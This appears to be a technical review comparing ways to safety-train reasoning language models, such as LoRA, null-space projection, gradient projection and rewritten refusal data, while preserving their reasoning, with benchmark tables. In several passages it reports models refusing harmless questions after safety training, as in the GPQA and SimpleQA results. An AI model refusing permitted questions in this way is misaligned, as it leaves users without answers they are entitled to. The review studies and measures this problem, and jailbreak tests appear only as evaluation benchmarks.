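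*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B. Both methods used the DirectRefusal data and the same learning rate. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten, and the researchers tested a checkpoint after each epoch. In the main runs, LoRA made a rank-1 change to each MLP matrix and did not change the attention matrices.

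To measure safety, the researchers gave each model the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers. They repeated the test with BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. To measure reasoning, they sampled eight answers per problem on AIME24, GPQA and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

LoRA made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and it kept their reasoning close to its original level, while full fine-tuning clearly reduced it. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on AIME24 and on both programming benchmarks, the Llama model lost a little on AIME24, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly. These results are among the most relevant evidence available because they come from large reasoning models trained on the dataset that produced the largest known safety tax.

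The size of LoRA's advantage is less certain because the comparison used only one learning rate, $5\times10^{-5}$. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so a rate that suits LoRA may do unnecessary damage when every weight can change. This rate was 50 times the one that *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* used for full fine-tuning of chat models. Running full fine-tuning at several lower rates would show how much of the gap comes from the rank limit.

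Full fine-tuning may also have destroyed less reasoning than it appeared to. The usual test code for the programming benchmarks starts the model's answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. The researchers removed this opening because it in effect forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code for problems it would otherwise often refuse. They suspect the same opening explains the high programming scores of a fully fine-tuned model in an earlier study. If so, LoRA's advantage on code may come partly from refusing fewer harmless problems. Neither safety benchmark measures such refusals directly, since both consist of harmful requests.

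### Which low-rank changes are enough

The researchers used the 14-billion-parameter model to test how small the update could be. They compared the Pareto frontier of each setting, which is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint from the same run beat on both safety and reasoning.

Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME24 and close to the best on GPQA. However, LoRA multiplies its update by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank, and the paper lists a constant $\alpha$ of 16. The multiplier would be 16 at rank 1 and 4 at rank 4, so the comparison may reflect the scale of the update as well as its rank.

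Training attention along with the MLP made little difference. Within the MLP, changing only the up projection worked about as well as changing all three matrices, and better on the programming benchmarks. Changing only the gate or down projection worked less well. The researchers leave the reason open, but the structure of the MLP suggests one. A rank-1 change to the up projection is $16\,b\,a^\top$ for two vectors $a$ and $b$, and it changes the output of the MLP by

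$$16\,(a^\top x)\;W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot b\big).$$

The number $a^\top x$ acts as a detector. If it is large on harmful requests and near zero on maths problems, the layer's output on maths problems barely changes. Because the gate values $\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)$ differ from token to token, a single detector can write to different directions in different contexts, whereas a rank-1 change to the down projection always writes to the same direction.

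The model has 48 layers and 14 billion parameters. Updating only the up projections in layers 17–32 matched updating them in all layers on AIME24 and GPQA and fell slightly short on the programming benchmarks. Updating them only in layers 5–20 or only in layers 25–40 did noticeably worse. A rank-1 update to 16 up projections has only about 300,000 trainable parameters.

The middle and late groups share layers 25–32, so the difference between them must come from layers 17–24 and 33–40. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing layer 23 of 28 did the most damage to mathematics. That layer is at about the same relative depth as layer 39 here, which is in the late group. Training the late layers may therefore do more harm because mathematics depends on them, but nobody has removed layers from this model to check. The layer test is still a form of localisation, and it suggests that the location of a low-rank update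 matters even when its rank is 1.

These comparisons use single training runs. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints by their scores on the test problems also favors lucky results, especially on AIME24, which has only 30 problems.

### LoRA in other tests

LoRA did not work as well in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers measured this model's general ability with three language-understanding tasks: COPA (choosing a cause or effect), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and CB (judging whether a speaker is committed to a claim).

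*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* also includes LoRA as a baseline, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 10,000 refusal examples, LoRA preserved less of the models' instruction-following ability than full fine-tuning did, as measured by IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a length limit. After supervised training, the Llama model scored 51.2% with LoRA and 57.1% with full fine-tuning, and the Qwen model scored 51.4% and 57.3%. When DPO followed the supervised stage, the Llama model scored 16.8% with LoRA and 43.3% with full fine-tuning, and the Qwen model scored 29.4% and 51.9%.

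After both stages, Llama trained with LoRA scored 10.3% on GPQA. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model was probably refusing questions or failing to state an answer in the required form. The score is poor evidence about the model's scientific reasoning, but it shows that a rank limit alone cannot stop refusal from spreading to harmless questions.

The two papers may disagree about LoRA because they set its learning rate differently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* used a rate of $10^{-4}$ for its LoRA baseline, 100 times its rate for full fine-tuning, which favours full fine-tuning when comparing how much ability remains. The paper that recommends LoRA used the same rate for both methods, which favours LoRA. The papers also used different models, data and benchmarks.

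The QLoRA run on s1.1-7B in the distribution-refinement paper is a closer comparison because it used a large reasoning model and DirectRefusal. The model kept its reasoning ability, but its safety did not improve. LoRA can therefore fail by changing the model too little or too much, and the rank alone doesn't determine which.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* leaves out jailbreaks, on the grounds that they usually call for other defences, such as input filters. This is a serious gap, because a rank-1 update that detects plainly worded requests might miss disguised ones. Evidence from chat models is mixed. Against two jailbreak methods that rephrase a request persuasively, the LoRA baselines after supervised training were about as safe as full fine-tuning in Llama (96.6 versus 97.3 out of 100) and safer in Qwen (95.5 versus 90.5). But in the *NeST* experiments,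 rank-1 LoRA protected less well against jailbreaks than full fine-tuning.

### Null-space projection with GRPO

Niu and colleagues tested null-space projection on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), first computes the projection matrix $P$ from the inputs $K$ recorded on 1,000 examples of general instructions, maths and code. It uses $KK^\top$ instead of $K$ to save memory. With 4,096 input dimensions and, say, 300,000 recorded tokens, $K$ has 1.2 billion entries and $KK^\top$ has 16.8 million.

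During training, the model writes several responses to each safety prompt, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, supplies the rewards. NSPO multiplies the resulting GRPO gradient by $P$ before updating the weights, and uses no KL penalty. Training used 11,000 safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with human safety labels, and no general data.

The table compares NSPO with Safety DPO and W-DOOR. Safety DPO is ordinary DPO on pairs that differ in safety. W-DOOR combines supervised training on safe answers with a term that makes harmful answers less likely. OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems in maths and physics, and SORRY-Bench contains 440 unsafe instructions. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the last two columns.

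| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | HarmBench attacks | SORRY-Bench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 75.4 | 27.6 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama, safety DPO | 62.6 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 14.8 |
| Llama, W-DOOR | 71.1 | 20.1 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama, NSPO | 76.4 | 27.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen, before | 81.7 | 74.8 | 37.8 | 13.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen, safety DPO | 80.7 | 74.3 | 35.6 | 18.3 | 40.9 |
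| Qwen, W-DOOR | 57.9 | 37.2 | 15.2 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen, NSPO | 82.0 | 75.1 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

In Llama, safety DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy by 12.9 points, while NSPO raised it slightly, though the gain was small enough to be noise. The two methods produced about equally safe models on SORRY-Bench, so weaker safety training does not explain NSPO's better maths score. NSPO's largest loss was on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, where the model's win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

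In Qwen, safety DPO is a poor comparison for NSPO because it did little to improve safety. It lowered the GSM8K score by only about one point, but the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose from 13.8% to 18.3%. W-DOOR is a better comparison because it matched NSPO on HarmBench and was somewhat safer on SORRY-Bench, but it lost 23.8 points on GSM8K and more than half of its OlympiadBench score.

Besides the projection, W-DOOR and NSPO differ in their training data, since NSPO learns from the model's own responses and W-DOOR from a fixed dataset. But GRPO with neither projection nor KL penalty lost much more general ability than NSPO did, so reinforcement learning does not explain the whole difference.

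Neither model was a large reasoning model, and both already refused most harmful requests. Before training, HarmBench attacks succeeded against them 7.5% and 13.8% of the time. A reasoning model that answers half of all harmful requests would have much more to learn, and the directions that projection leaves open might not be enough for that.

Charts by Niu and colleagues suggest that NSPO moved the weights further than GRPO did, with or without a KL penalty, yet changed activations on general prompts less than GRPO did without the penalty. This is what should happen if the projection preserves what the matrices compute on ordinary text while letting the weights change. But the charts use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and doesn't preserve distances reliably.

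### Does the choice of protected inputs matter?

If NSPO works by protecting the inputs that maths uses, recording inputs from maths problems should protect maths best. Niu and colleagues varied the text used for this recording in Qwen.

| Recorded text | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 81.7 | 74.8 | 37.8 | 94.4 |
| code | 83.2 | 74.9 | 38.7 | 92.4 |
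| general instructions | 83.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 | 93.7 |
| maths | 82.9 | 75.1 | 37.9 | 94.2 |
| mixture | 83.1 | 75.0 | 38.5 | 94.4 |

Maths text protected maths performance no better than code or general instructions did. This helps rule out the worry that the main experiment favoured GSM8K because its recorded maths problems came from that benchmark. It also counts against the idea that NSPO depends on locating reasoning. Most text may use nearly the same main input directions, in which case any broad sample would protect maths.

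The detailed scores give little support to the trade-off between ability and safety that Niu and colleagues report for the sample size and the eigenvalue threshold. As the number of samples rose from 512 to 2,048, GSM8K accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.2% and then fell to 82.5%. The attack success rate on ALERT, a set of adversarial prompts, rose from 0.6% to 1.2%, or about 16 more successful attacks in 2,500 prompts. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, changed GSM8K accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 23.0% to 21.1%.

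Differences between runs may be just as large. Three sets of results, apparently from nearly the same settings (mixed text, about 1,000 samples and a threshold of 0.0005), include GSM8K scores of 82.0%, 82.2% and 83.1%.

NSPO is thus not very sensitive to its settings, which is convenient for a developer but makes its success harder to explain. The published tables don't include the number of directions the projection left available for updates, or a comparison of $P$ with a projection onto a random subspace of the same size. If a random subspace preserved maths performance equally well, the benefit would come from restricting the update, as it does with LoRA, rather than from using the recorded inputs to choose the subspace.

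The projection made each training step about 5% slower in Llama and 8% slower in Qwen than the same GRPO training without projection or a KL penalty, and it used about 3 GB more memory. The method computes the eigenvectors only once, before training.

### Removing reference gradients

The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), protects average losses instead of the outputs of each matrix. Its standard version uses 200 examples of helpful answers from UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful answers from HaluEval. At regular intervals, it computes one gradient on a batch from each set, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and turns them into two perpendicular directions of unit length:

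$$u_1=\frac{g_1}{\lVert g_1\rVert},\qquad u_2=\frac{g_2-\langle g_2,u_1\rangle u_1}{\lVert g_2-\langle g_2,u_1\rangle u_1\rVert}.$$

At every training step, it then subtracts the parts of the safety gradient that lie along $u_1$ and $u_2$. For example, if $g_1=(1,0,0)$, $g_2=(1,1,0)$ and the safety gradient is $(-3,2,5)$, then $u_1=(1,0,0)$, $u_2=(0,1,0)$ and the projected gradient is $(0,0,5)$. Subtracting the components along $g_1$ and $g_2$ separately would give $(0.5,2.5,5)$, and a step along that vector would still change both reference losses.

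The researchers recomputed the directions every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 steps in DPO. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first, then Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. StrongREJECT here measures resistance to the two persuasive jailbreak methods, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Training | StrongREJECT | GPQA | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
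| before | 56.6 / 44.8 | 22.9 / 34.2 | 67.3 / 64.3 | 1.9 / 3.3 |
| supervised | 97.3 / 90.5 | 24.6 / 34.2 | 57.1 / 57.3 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| supervised with OGPSA | 94.8 / 87.4 | 25.6 / 34.7 | 60.3 / 63.0 | 2.9 / 3.6 |
| DPO | 97.7 / 63.6 | 23.6 / 31.3 | 41.2 / 63.2 | 0.3 / 1.6 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 / 72.6 | 23.6 / 34.5 | 63.8 / 63.4 | 3.1 / 3.4 |
| supervised, then DPO | 99.9 / 95.5 | 26.9 / 31.0 | 43.3 / 51.9 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
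| supervised, then DPO, with OGPSA | 94.5 / 97.1 | 28.0 / 31.3 | 57.7 / 64.0 | 3.3 / 3.0 |

OGPSA helped the models keep following instructions. After both training stages, it raised IFEval scores by 14.4 points in Llama and 12.0 in Qwen, though Llama's resistance to jailbreaks was somewhat weaker. The cleanest improvement was in Qwen with DPO, where OGPSA raised all four of the paper's safety scores with almost no loss on other measures.

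GPQA accuracy hardly fell in any of these runs, and in Llama it rose, so there was little damage to reasoning to prevent. The paper also tested Qwen on mathematics, but it lists no scores from before safety training, so the safety tax there is unknown. After supervised training, OGPSA raised GSM8K accuracy from 89.6% to 90.8% and AIME24 accuracy from 8.8% to 9.2%. The AIME24 gain is about a tenth of one problem on average.

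The headline average makes OGPSA's benefit look broader than it was. The paper averages the relative change on ten benchmarks, and OGPSA raised the average gain after both training stages from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama. Small changes in SimpleQA count heavily in this average because its starting scores were so low. In Qwen, SimpleQA accuracy was 2.5 points higher with OGPSA, which accounted for about 86% of the improvement in the average. Without SimpleQA, OGPSA would average below ordinary training in Llama. The paper warns readers to interpret the average together with the individual scores.

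### What two directions can protect

OGPSA removes at most two directions from each update to Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion weights. Removing two random directions from a gradient of that size would change almost nothing, so the large effects on IFEval and SimpleQA show that the choice of directions matters. Niu and colleagues have weaker evidence of this for NSPO, which may remove many directions at once.

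It isn't clear that the directions represent distinct abilities. In supervised training, the truthfulness direction alone brought Qwen's SimpleQA accuracy back up from 0.8% to 3.7%, while the helpfulness direction brought it only to 1.2%. But a direction computed from 200 GSM8K problems brought it to 3.4%, and grade-school maths has little to do with factual recall. This may be because safety training had made the model decline ordinary questions, and any gradient favouring a direct answer opposes that change. If so, OGPSA preserves the model's tendency to answer more than it preserves any stored skill.

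The choice of direction may matter slightly. With the GSM8K direction, AIME24 accuracy was 11.0%, compared with 9.2% for the standard pair of directions and 8.8% without projection. The order was the same on AIME25, the 2025 competition, at 7.6%, 6.5% and 6.1%. All of these differences are smaller than one problem out of 30, so the experiment needs repeating on a model that can solve more of them.

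The number of reference examples mattered little. With DPO, 50 examples per direction gave nearly the same SimpleQA accuracy as 200. Recomputing the directions every two steps instead of every five raised StrongREJECT from 72.6 to 80.6 but lowered IFEval from 63.4% to 59.9%.

OGPSA also passed a harder safety test than those used on LoRA or NSPO. The test was I-GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for text that breaks its refusals. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the original Qwen model, 54% against the DPO model and 24% against the DPO model with OGPSA. After supervised training, it succeeded 32% of the time without OGPSA and 26% with it.

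The extra gradients lengthened supervised training by about 60%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although the model processed only about a tenth more text. Plain training requires even fewer resources with LoRA, which needs less memory and no reference data.

### Projection during reasoning training

Sun and colleagues designed SAVeR² for large reasoning models, and report tests on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. It has three stages.

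In the first, a stronger reasoning model writes answers to harmful requests. Each answer assesses the request, explains what is harmful about it, refuses and suggests a safe alternative. Supervised training on these answers teaches the model to reason about safety before reinforcement learning begins.

In the second stage, the method selects problems by difficulty. The model attempts each safety or reasoning problem several times, and the problem's difficulty is one minus the average reward. Sun and colleagues discard the easiest problems, because a model that nearly always succeeds gets almost no learning signal from them. They then sample mostly around a target difficulty that depends on the model's size.

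The third stage is GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests, reasoning problems and harmless prompts. The safety reward is

$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+\alpha_1R_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha_2R_{\text{consistent}}+\alpha_3R_{\text{useful}}.$$

The safety reward has four parts. They reward the model for explicitly assessing safety in its chain of thought, keeping both the thought and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving useful, safe advice. Another language model scores these parts using guidelines written for each request. For reasoning, the method checks final answers in maths and runs the programs in coding tasks.

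Before projecting the safety gradient against the average reasoning gradient, SAVeR² gives each reasoning problem $i$, with gradient $v_i$, a conflict score

$$\phi_i=\max\big(0,\,-\langle g_s,v_i\rangle\big)$$

and keeps only the problems with the lowest scores.

A small example shows the drawback of this selection. The safety gradient is $(-3,4)$, and three reasoning problems have gradients $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0.5,0.5)$ and $C=(1,0.5)$. Their conflict scores are 3, 0 and 1. The table compares projecting against the average of all three gradients with dropping $A$ and projecting against the average of $B$ and $C$. It leaves out the separate training step on the reasoning problems.

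| Reasoning problems used | Squared length of safety gradient kept | Rise in loss on $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 93% | $1.8\,\eta$ |
| $B$ and $C$ | 99.7% | $2.8\,\eta$ |
| none (no projection) | 100% | $3.0\,\eta$ |

Selection preserves nearly all of the safety gradient but leaves problem $A$ almost unprotected. If the problems with the highest conflict scores require the same skill, such as checking an answer before accepting it, safety training could weaken that skill while the average loss on the selected problems stays level. Reporting accuracy separately for the rejected problems would show whether this happens.

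SAVeR² made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B much safer while lowering its average reasoning accuracy by only 0.7 points. This result doesn't isolate the projection's contribution, because the model also trained on reasoning problems with rewards for correct answers, and the other safety methods in the comparison used different data. Measuring that contribution requires two runs with the same data, rewards and problem selection, one with projection and one without.

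The selection also requires computing the product of the safety gradient with each candidate problem's gradient. This computation grows with the number of candidates, whereas OGPSA needs only one gradient per reference set every few steps.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What it restricts or protects | Data used for protection | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | rank of each weight change | none | three distilled reasoning models, 7–14 billion parameters |
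| NSPO | each matrix's outputs on recorded text | 1,000 general examples, recorded once | two chat models, 7–8 billion |
| OGPSA | average loss on each reference set | 200 examples per set, reused throughout training | chat models, 0.5–8 billion |
| SAVeR² | average loss on selected reasoning problems | reasoning problems at every step | reasoning models, 1.5–671 billion |

LoRA and SAVeR² have the most relevant tests, but LoRA doesn't locate reasoning-critical parameters, and SAVeR² combines projection with continued reasoning training. NSPO and OGPSA are the methods whose protective effect is easiest to isolate, but they have results only for chat models. To protect long chains of thought, NSPO would probably have to record examples of them. OGPSA would need reference solutions that include long chains of thought, or its gradients would favour answering directly over reasoning at length.

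The four methods can't be ranked by their scores, which come from different models, training data and safety tests. Applying NSPO's projection to supervised training on DirectRefusal in one of the distilled reasoning models would allow a direct comparison with LoRA.

### Adding projection to LoRA

One experiment in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* tested whether a protected subspace improves on LoRA in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The paper first measured how much safety updates overlap with the model's original weights. LoRA's updates overlapped less than those of full fine-tuning in most types of matrix, though sometimes only slightly.

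The researchers then tried to reduce the overlap further. A penalty during training made no significant difference. Their more successful method changed the finished LoRA update, $\Delta$, by removing everything along the 64 strongest output directions $U$ and input directions $V$ of the original matrix:

$$\Delta'=\lambda\,(I-UU^\top)\,\Delta\,(I-VV^\top).$$

Without rescaling ($\lambda=1$), the model became less safe, so the researchers also tried larger values of $\lambda$. The best version beat ordinary rank-4 LoRA on both safety and reasoning, with reasoning measured by AIME24 or GPQA. Its trade-off between safety and reasoning was slightly better than LoRA's on MBPP+ and slightly worse on HumanEval+. The researchers call the gains modest and inconsistent, and trying several values of $\lambda$ gave the method extra chances to produce a good result.

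Removing only the input directions, the variant closest to NSPO, brought no significant improvement. But the strongest directions of a weight matrix aren't necessarily the ones the model uses for reasoning, because they describe how the matrix responds to any input, including inputs that rarely occur in a maths solution. A more direct test of whether locating reasoning adds anything to LoRA would replace $V$ with the main input directions recorded on long chains of thought and compare the result with using the same number of random directions.

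## Comparison with data mixing, KL penalties and reinforcement learning

Developers had simpler ways to preserve a model's abilities before anyone proposed protecting particular weights. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* cites InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose developers mixed ordinary next-word training into its reinforcement learning. KL penalties were also common in reinforcement learning of this kind. Neither technique requires knowing which weights matter, so parameter protection is worth the extra work only if it preserves more reasoning at the same level of safety.

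### Mixing in general data

The same paper compares data mixing with its projection method, OGPSA, which removes the part of each safety update that would change the loss on a few hundred reference examples. The mixed runs added 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback to 10,000 refusal examples. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first, then Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, and the WildChat score is the share of toxic requests that the model refused.

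| Training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 56.6 / 44.8 | 15.8 / 16.0 | 22.9 / 34.2 | 67.3 / 64.3 |
| supervised | 97.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 64.2 | 24.6 / 34.2 | 57.1 / 57.3 |
| supervised, mixed data | 71.4 / 70.4 | 14.4 / 26.6 | 23.4 / 23.6 | 58.6 / 53.4 |
| supervised, OGPSA | 94.8 / 87.4 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 25.6 / 34.7 | 60.3 / 63.0 |
| DPO | 97.7 / 63.6 | 42.8 / 41.4 | 23.6 / 31.3 | 41.2 / 63.2 |
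| DPO, mixed data | 57.3 / 46.9 | 15.4 / 21.0 | 24.2 / 32.2 | 64.5 / 62.9 |
| DPO, OGPSA | 85.9 / 72.6 | 38.4 / 49.4 | 23.6 / 34.5 | 63.8 / 63.4 |

With DPO, data mixing preserved Llama's instruction following, but the model gained almost no safety. It resisted jailbreaks about as poorly as before training, and its refusal rate on the harmful prompts in XSTest fell from 88.5% to 63.0%. With supervised training, mixing removed much of the safety gain and didn't reliably preserve ability. Qwen's GPQA score dropped by more than ten points, although refusal training alone had left it unchanged, so the general examples seem to have caused the drop.

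Models trained with OGPSA were clearly safer than those trained with data mixing in all four comparisons and followed instructions better in three. This is good evidence against the mixture tested, but the researchers tried only one ratio, and the general examples were much longer than the refusals. In supervised training, mixing increased the data from 4.0 to 25.2 million tokens, so about five-sixths of it was unrelated to safety. A smaller share of general data might have preserved more of the safety gain.

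UltraFeedback also contains general instructions rather than long worked solutions, and the paper's maths tests include no run with mixed data. The paper therefore doesn't compare projection with the most obvious remedy for the safety tax, which is to add maths problems with full chains of thought to the refusals.

Niu and colleagues compare their projection method, NSPO, with two other ways of combining safety with helpfulness. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 75.4% on GSM8K before training. DPO on an equal mixture of safety and helpfulness preferences lowered this to 63.8%, hardly better than DPO on safety preferences alone (62.6%), and HarmBench attacks succeeded almost three times as often (15.6% against 5.7%). BFPO, which combines the safety and helpfulness labels in a single training target, scored 78.3% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for NSPO, so maths scores can be maintained without projection.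 NSPO was safer, with 0.2% of HarmBench attacks succeeding, compared with 4.2% for BFPO.

### Averaging the weights

A developer can also average the weights of the model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* traces this technique to *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, a 2022 paper by Wortsman and colleagues on image classifiers. If training changes the weights by $\delta$, averaging gives

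$$\theta=\theta_0+a\,\delta,$$

where $a$ is the share given to the trained model. This shrinks the whole change without choosing among weights or directions.

Averaging might help because, near the starting point, the safety loss falls roughly in proportion to $a$, while the loss on old abilities rises with $a^2$ if the original model is at a minimum of that loss. An equal average should then keep half of the safety gain with a quarter of the damage to old abilities.

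The published scores come close to this prediction. In five of the six comparisons (two models, each with three training pipelines), the averaged model kept 40% to 62% of the gain on StrongREJECT and 15% to 37% of the loss on IFEval. In the sixth, DPO had lowered Qwen's IFEval score by only about one point, so there was little loss to reduce.

This gives a rough way to compare averaging with projection at equal safety. After supervised training, OGPSA kept 93% of Qwen's StrongREJECT gain with only 18% of its IFEval loss. The same formula predicts that an average with 93% of the gain would have about 87% of the loss. In Llama with DPO, OGPSA kept 71% of the gain with 13% of the loss, while the formula predicts 51% of the loss for an average with the same gain. So OGPSA seems to do more than shrink the update, at least for instruction following. GPQA scores changed too little in these runs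 to show whether this also holds for reasoning.

### KL penalties on safety prompts

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with two versions of GRPO. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but substantially reduced their general ability. With the penalty, the models kept most of that ability but became much less safe. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with projection, did well on both safety and general ability. They show the scores in a chart but don't list the values.

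The penalty does pull the model back towards its unsafe starting point, as Niu and colleagues object, but its strength matters too. Suppose a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. In the ideal solution to the penalised problem, the odds of a safe answer rise by a factor of

$$e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so a model that started out safe half the time would end up safe more than 99.99% of the time. This is only a guide, because GRPO rescales its rewards and real training stops well short of the optimum. Still, it suggests that the penalised model may have learned too slowly, which longer training could fix.

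The paper describes only one penalty strength $\beta$ for this comparison, but gives it as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in the list of settings. A fair test would vary $\beta$ and plot safety against ability, because NSPO might beat the penalty only when $\beta$ is badly chosen.

Another weakness is that the KL penalty applied only to safety prompts, where the developer wanted the model to change. A penalty on ordinary problems would target the abilities worth keeping.

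### Rewriting refusals in the model's own style

Developers can also change the safety examples themselves. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, from February 2026, introduces DGR, which has the target model restate each example's chain of thought in its own words, then the answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains phrases in which the model comments on the task, DGR keeps the original text.

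The experiments used DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. R1-ACT contains 959 examples in which the model restates the problem, assesses its harmfulness and then responds. Plain training and DGR used the same settings and changed all the weights. The reasoning tests for the 32-billion-parameter model were slightly different. All figures are percentages.

| Model and data | Reasoning before | Original text | Rewritten text | Safe answers, original → rewritten |
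|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 → 93.9 |

On DirectRefusal, rewriting the text recovered 30.2 points of the smaller model's average, or 77% of the loss, even though training could still change every weight. In Aguilar's experiments on invented facts, choosing which weights to freeze recovered about a third of the loss that remained after he froze attention. The tasks are too different to rank the two methods, but such a large effect from changing only the text is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer must locate the right weights.

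A mismatch in style may not explain the whole effect. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought in every example, and R1-ACT repeats a fixed structure. Rewriting breaks up both patterns. STAR-1 has more varied reasoning, which also came from another model, yet rewriting it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. The large gains may therefore come mainly from removing a template that the model would otherwise copy into its maths answers.

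The paper supports its explanation with a correlation between lost reasoning and distribution shift. As the rewritten share of 600 DirectRefusal examples rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the trained model's answers became more similar to the original model's. But the researchers measured this similarity on answers to MATH500 problems after training. A model that can no longer solve the problems, or refuses them, will write different answers, so the shift could be a result of the damage rather than its cause. Measuring how unusual the training examples looked to the model before training would avoid this problem.

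### Safety examples from the model itself

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) made that measurement for a related method in *THINKSAFE*. ThinkSafe trains a model only on its own responses. For harmful prompts, it adds an instruction telling the original model that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse, then records the resulting chain of thought and answer. For harmless prompts, it records the model's ordinary response. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, filters both sets, and the model then trains on them without the added instruction.

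The theory behind ThinkSafe concerns how far the training answers lie from the model's own. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to one prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that the classifier accepts an answer drawn from it. Rescaling the accepted answers so that their probabilities sum to one gives $p^+$, which equals $p/\alpha$ on those answers. For any other set of accepted answers with distribution $r$, substituting $p=\alpha p^+$ gives

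$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\ln\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

The first term is unavoidable if the model is to become safe. The second is zero only if $r=p^+$, so the model's own safe answers are the closest possible target.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses in style A 15% of the time and refuses in style B 5% of the time. The table shows three possible training targets.

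| Source of refusals | Style A | Style B | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own | 75% | 25% | 1.61 |
| the model's own, with an instruction to refuse | 60% | 40% | 1.66 |
| another model | 10% | 90% | 2.56 |

The instruction distorts the target slightly but produces many more refusals to train on. Lee and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction out. They sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe, which happens with probability $\alpha^5$, or about 0.03% in the example. This left mostly prompts that the model already handled well. On Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-answer rates and one unnecessary-refusal rate was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training without the instruction and 4.5% after training with it.

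The main tests covered seven reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The results below are averages of the published scores over all seven. The safety score again combines harmful answers with unnecessary refusals, and lower is better.

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| before | 37.0 | 64.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 36.3 | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 37.4 | 62.9 |
| STAR-1 | 28.9 | 63.5 |
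| ThinkSafe | 21.0 | 65.5 |

SafeChain is the most useful comparison because it used the same prompts as ThinkSafe but took its answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. ThinkSafe did better on both measures, but its safety advantage is probably overstated because Llama Guard 3 selected ThinkSafe's training answers and also judged three of the four safety tests.

The advantage in reasoning was small partly because safety fine-tuning did little harm to reasoning in these tests. All the methods used LoRA on the query and value matrices, and even DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores by only 1.5 points on average. This agrees with the earlier evidence that low-rank training greatly reduces the safety tax.

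A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that the training text affects how much reasoning is lost. Lee and colleagues generated data with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using the same instruction to refuse, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on it. Qwen3's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points even with LoRA. The source model was the weaker reasoner, and the data included its answers to harmless prompts, so copying its habits might explain part of the loss. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because a fall of that size would leave Qwen3 at about 42%, below the source model's own 54%.

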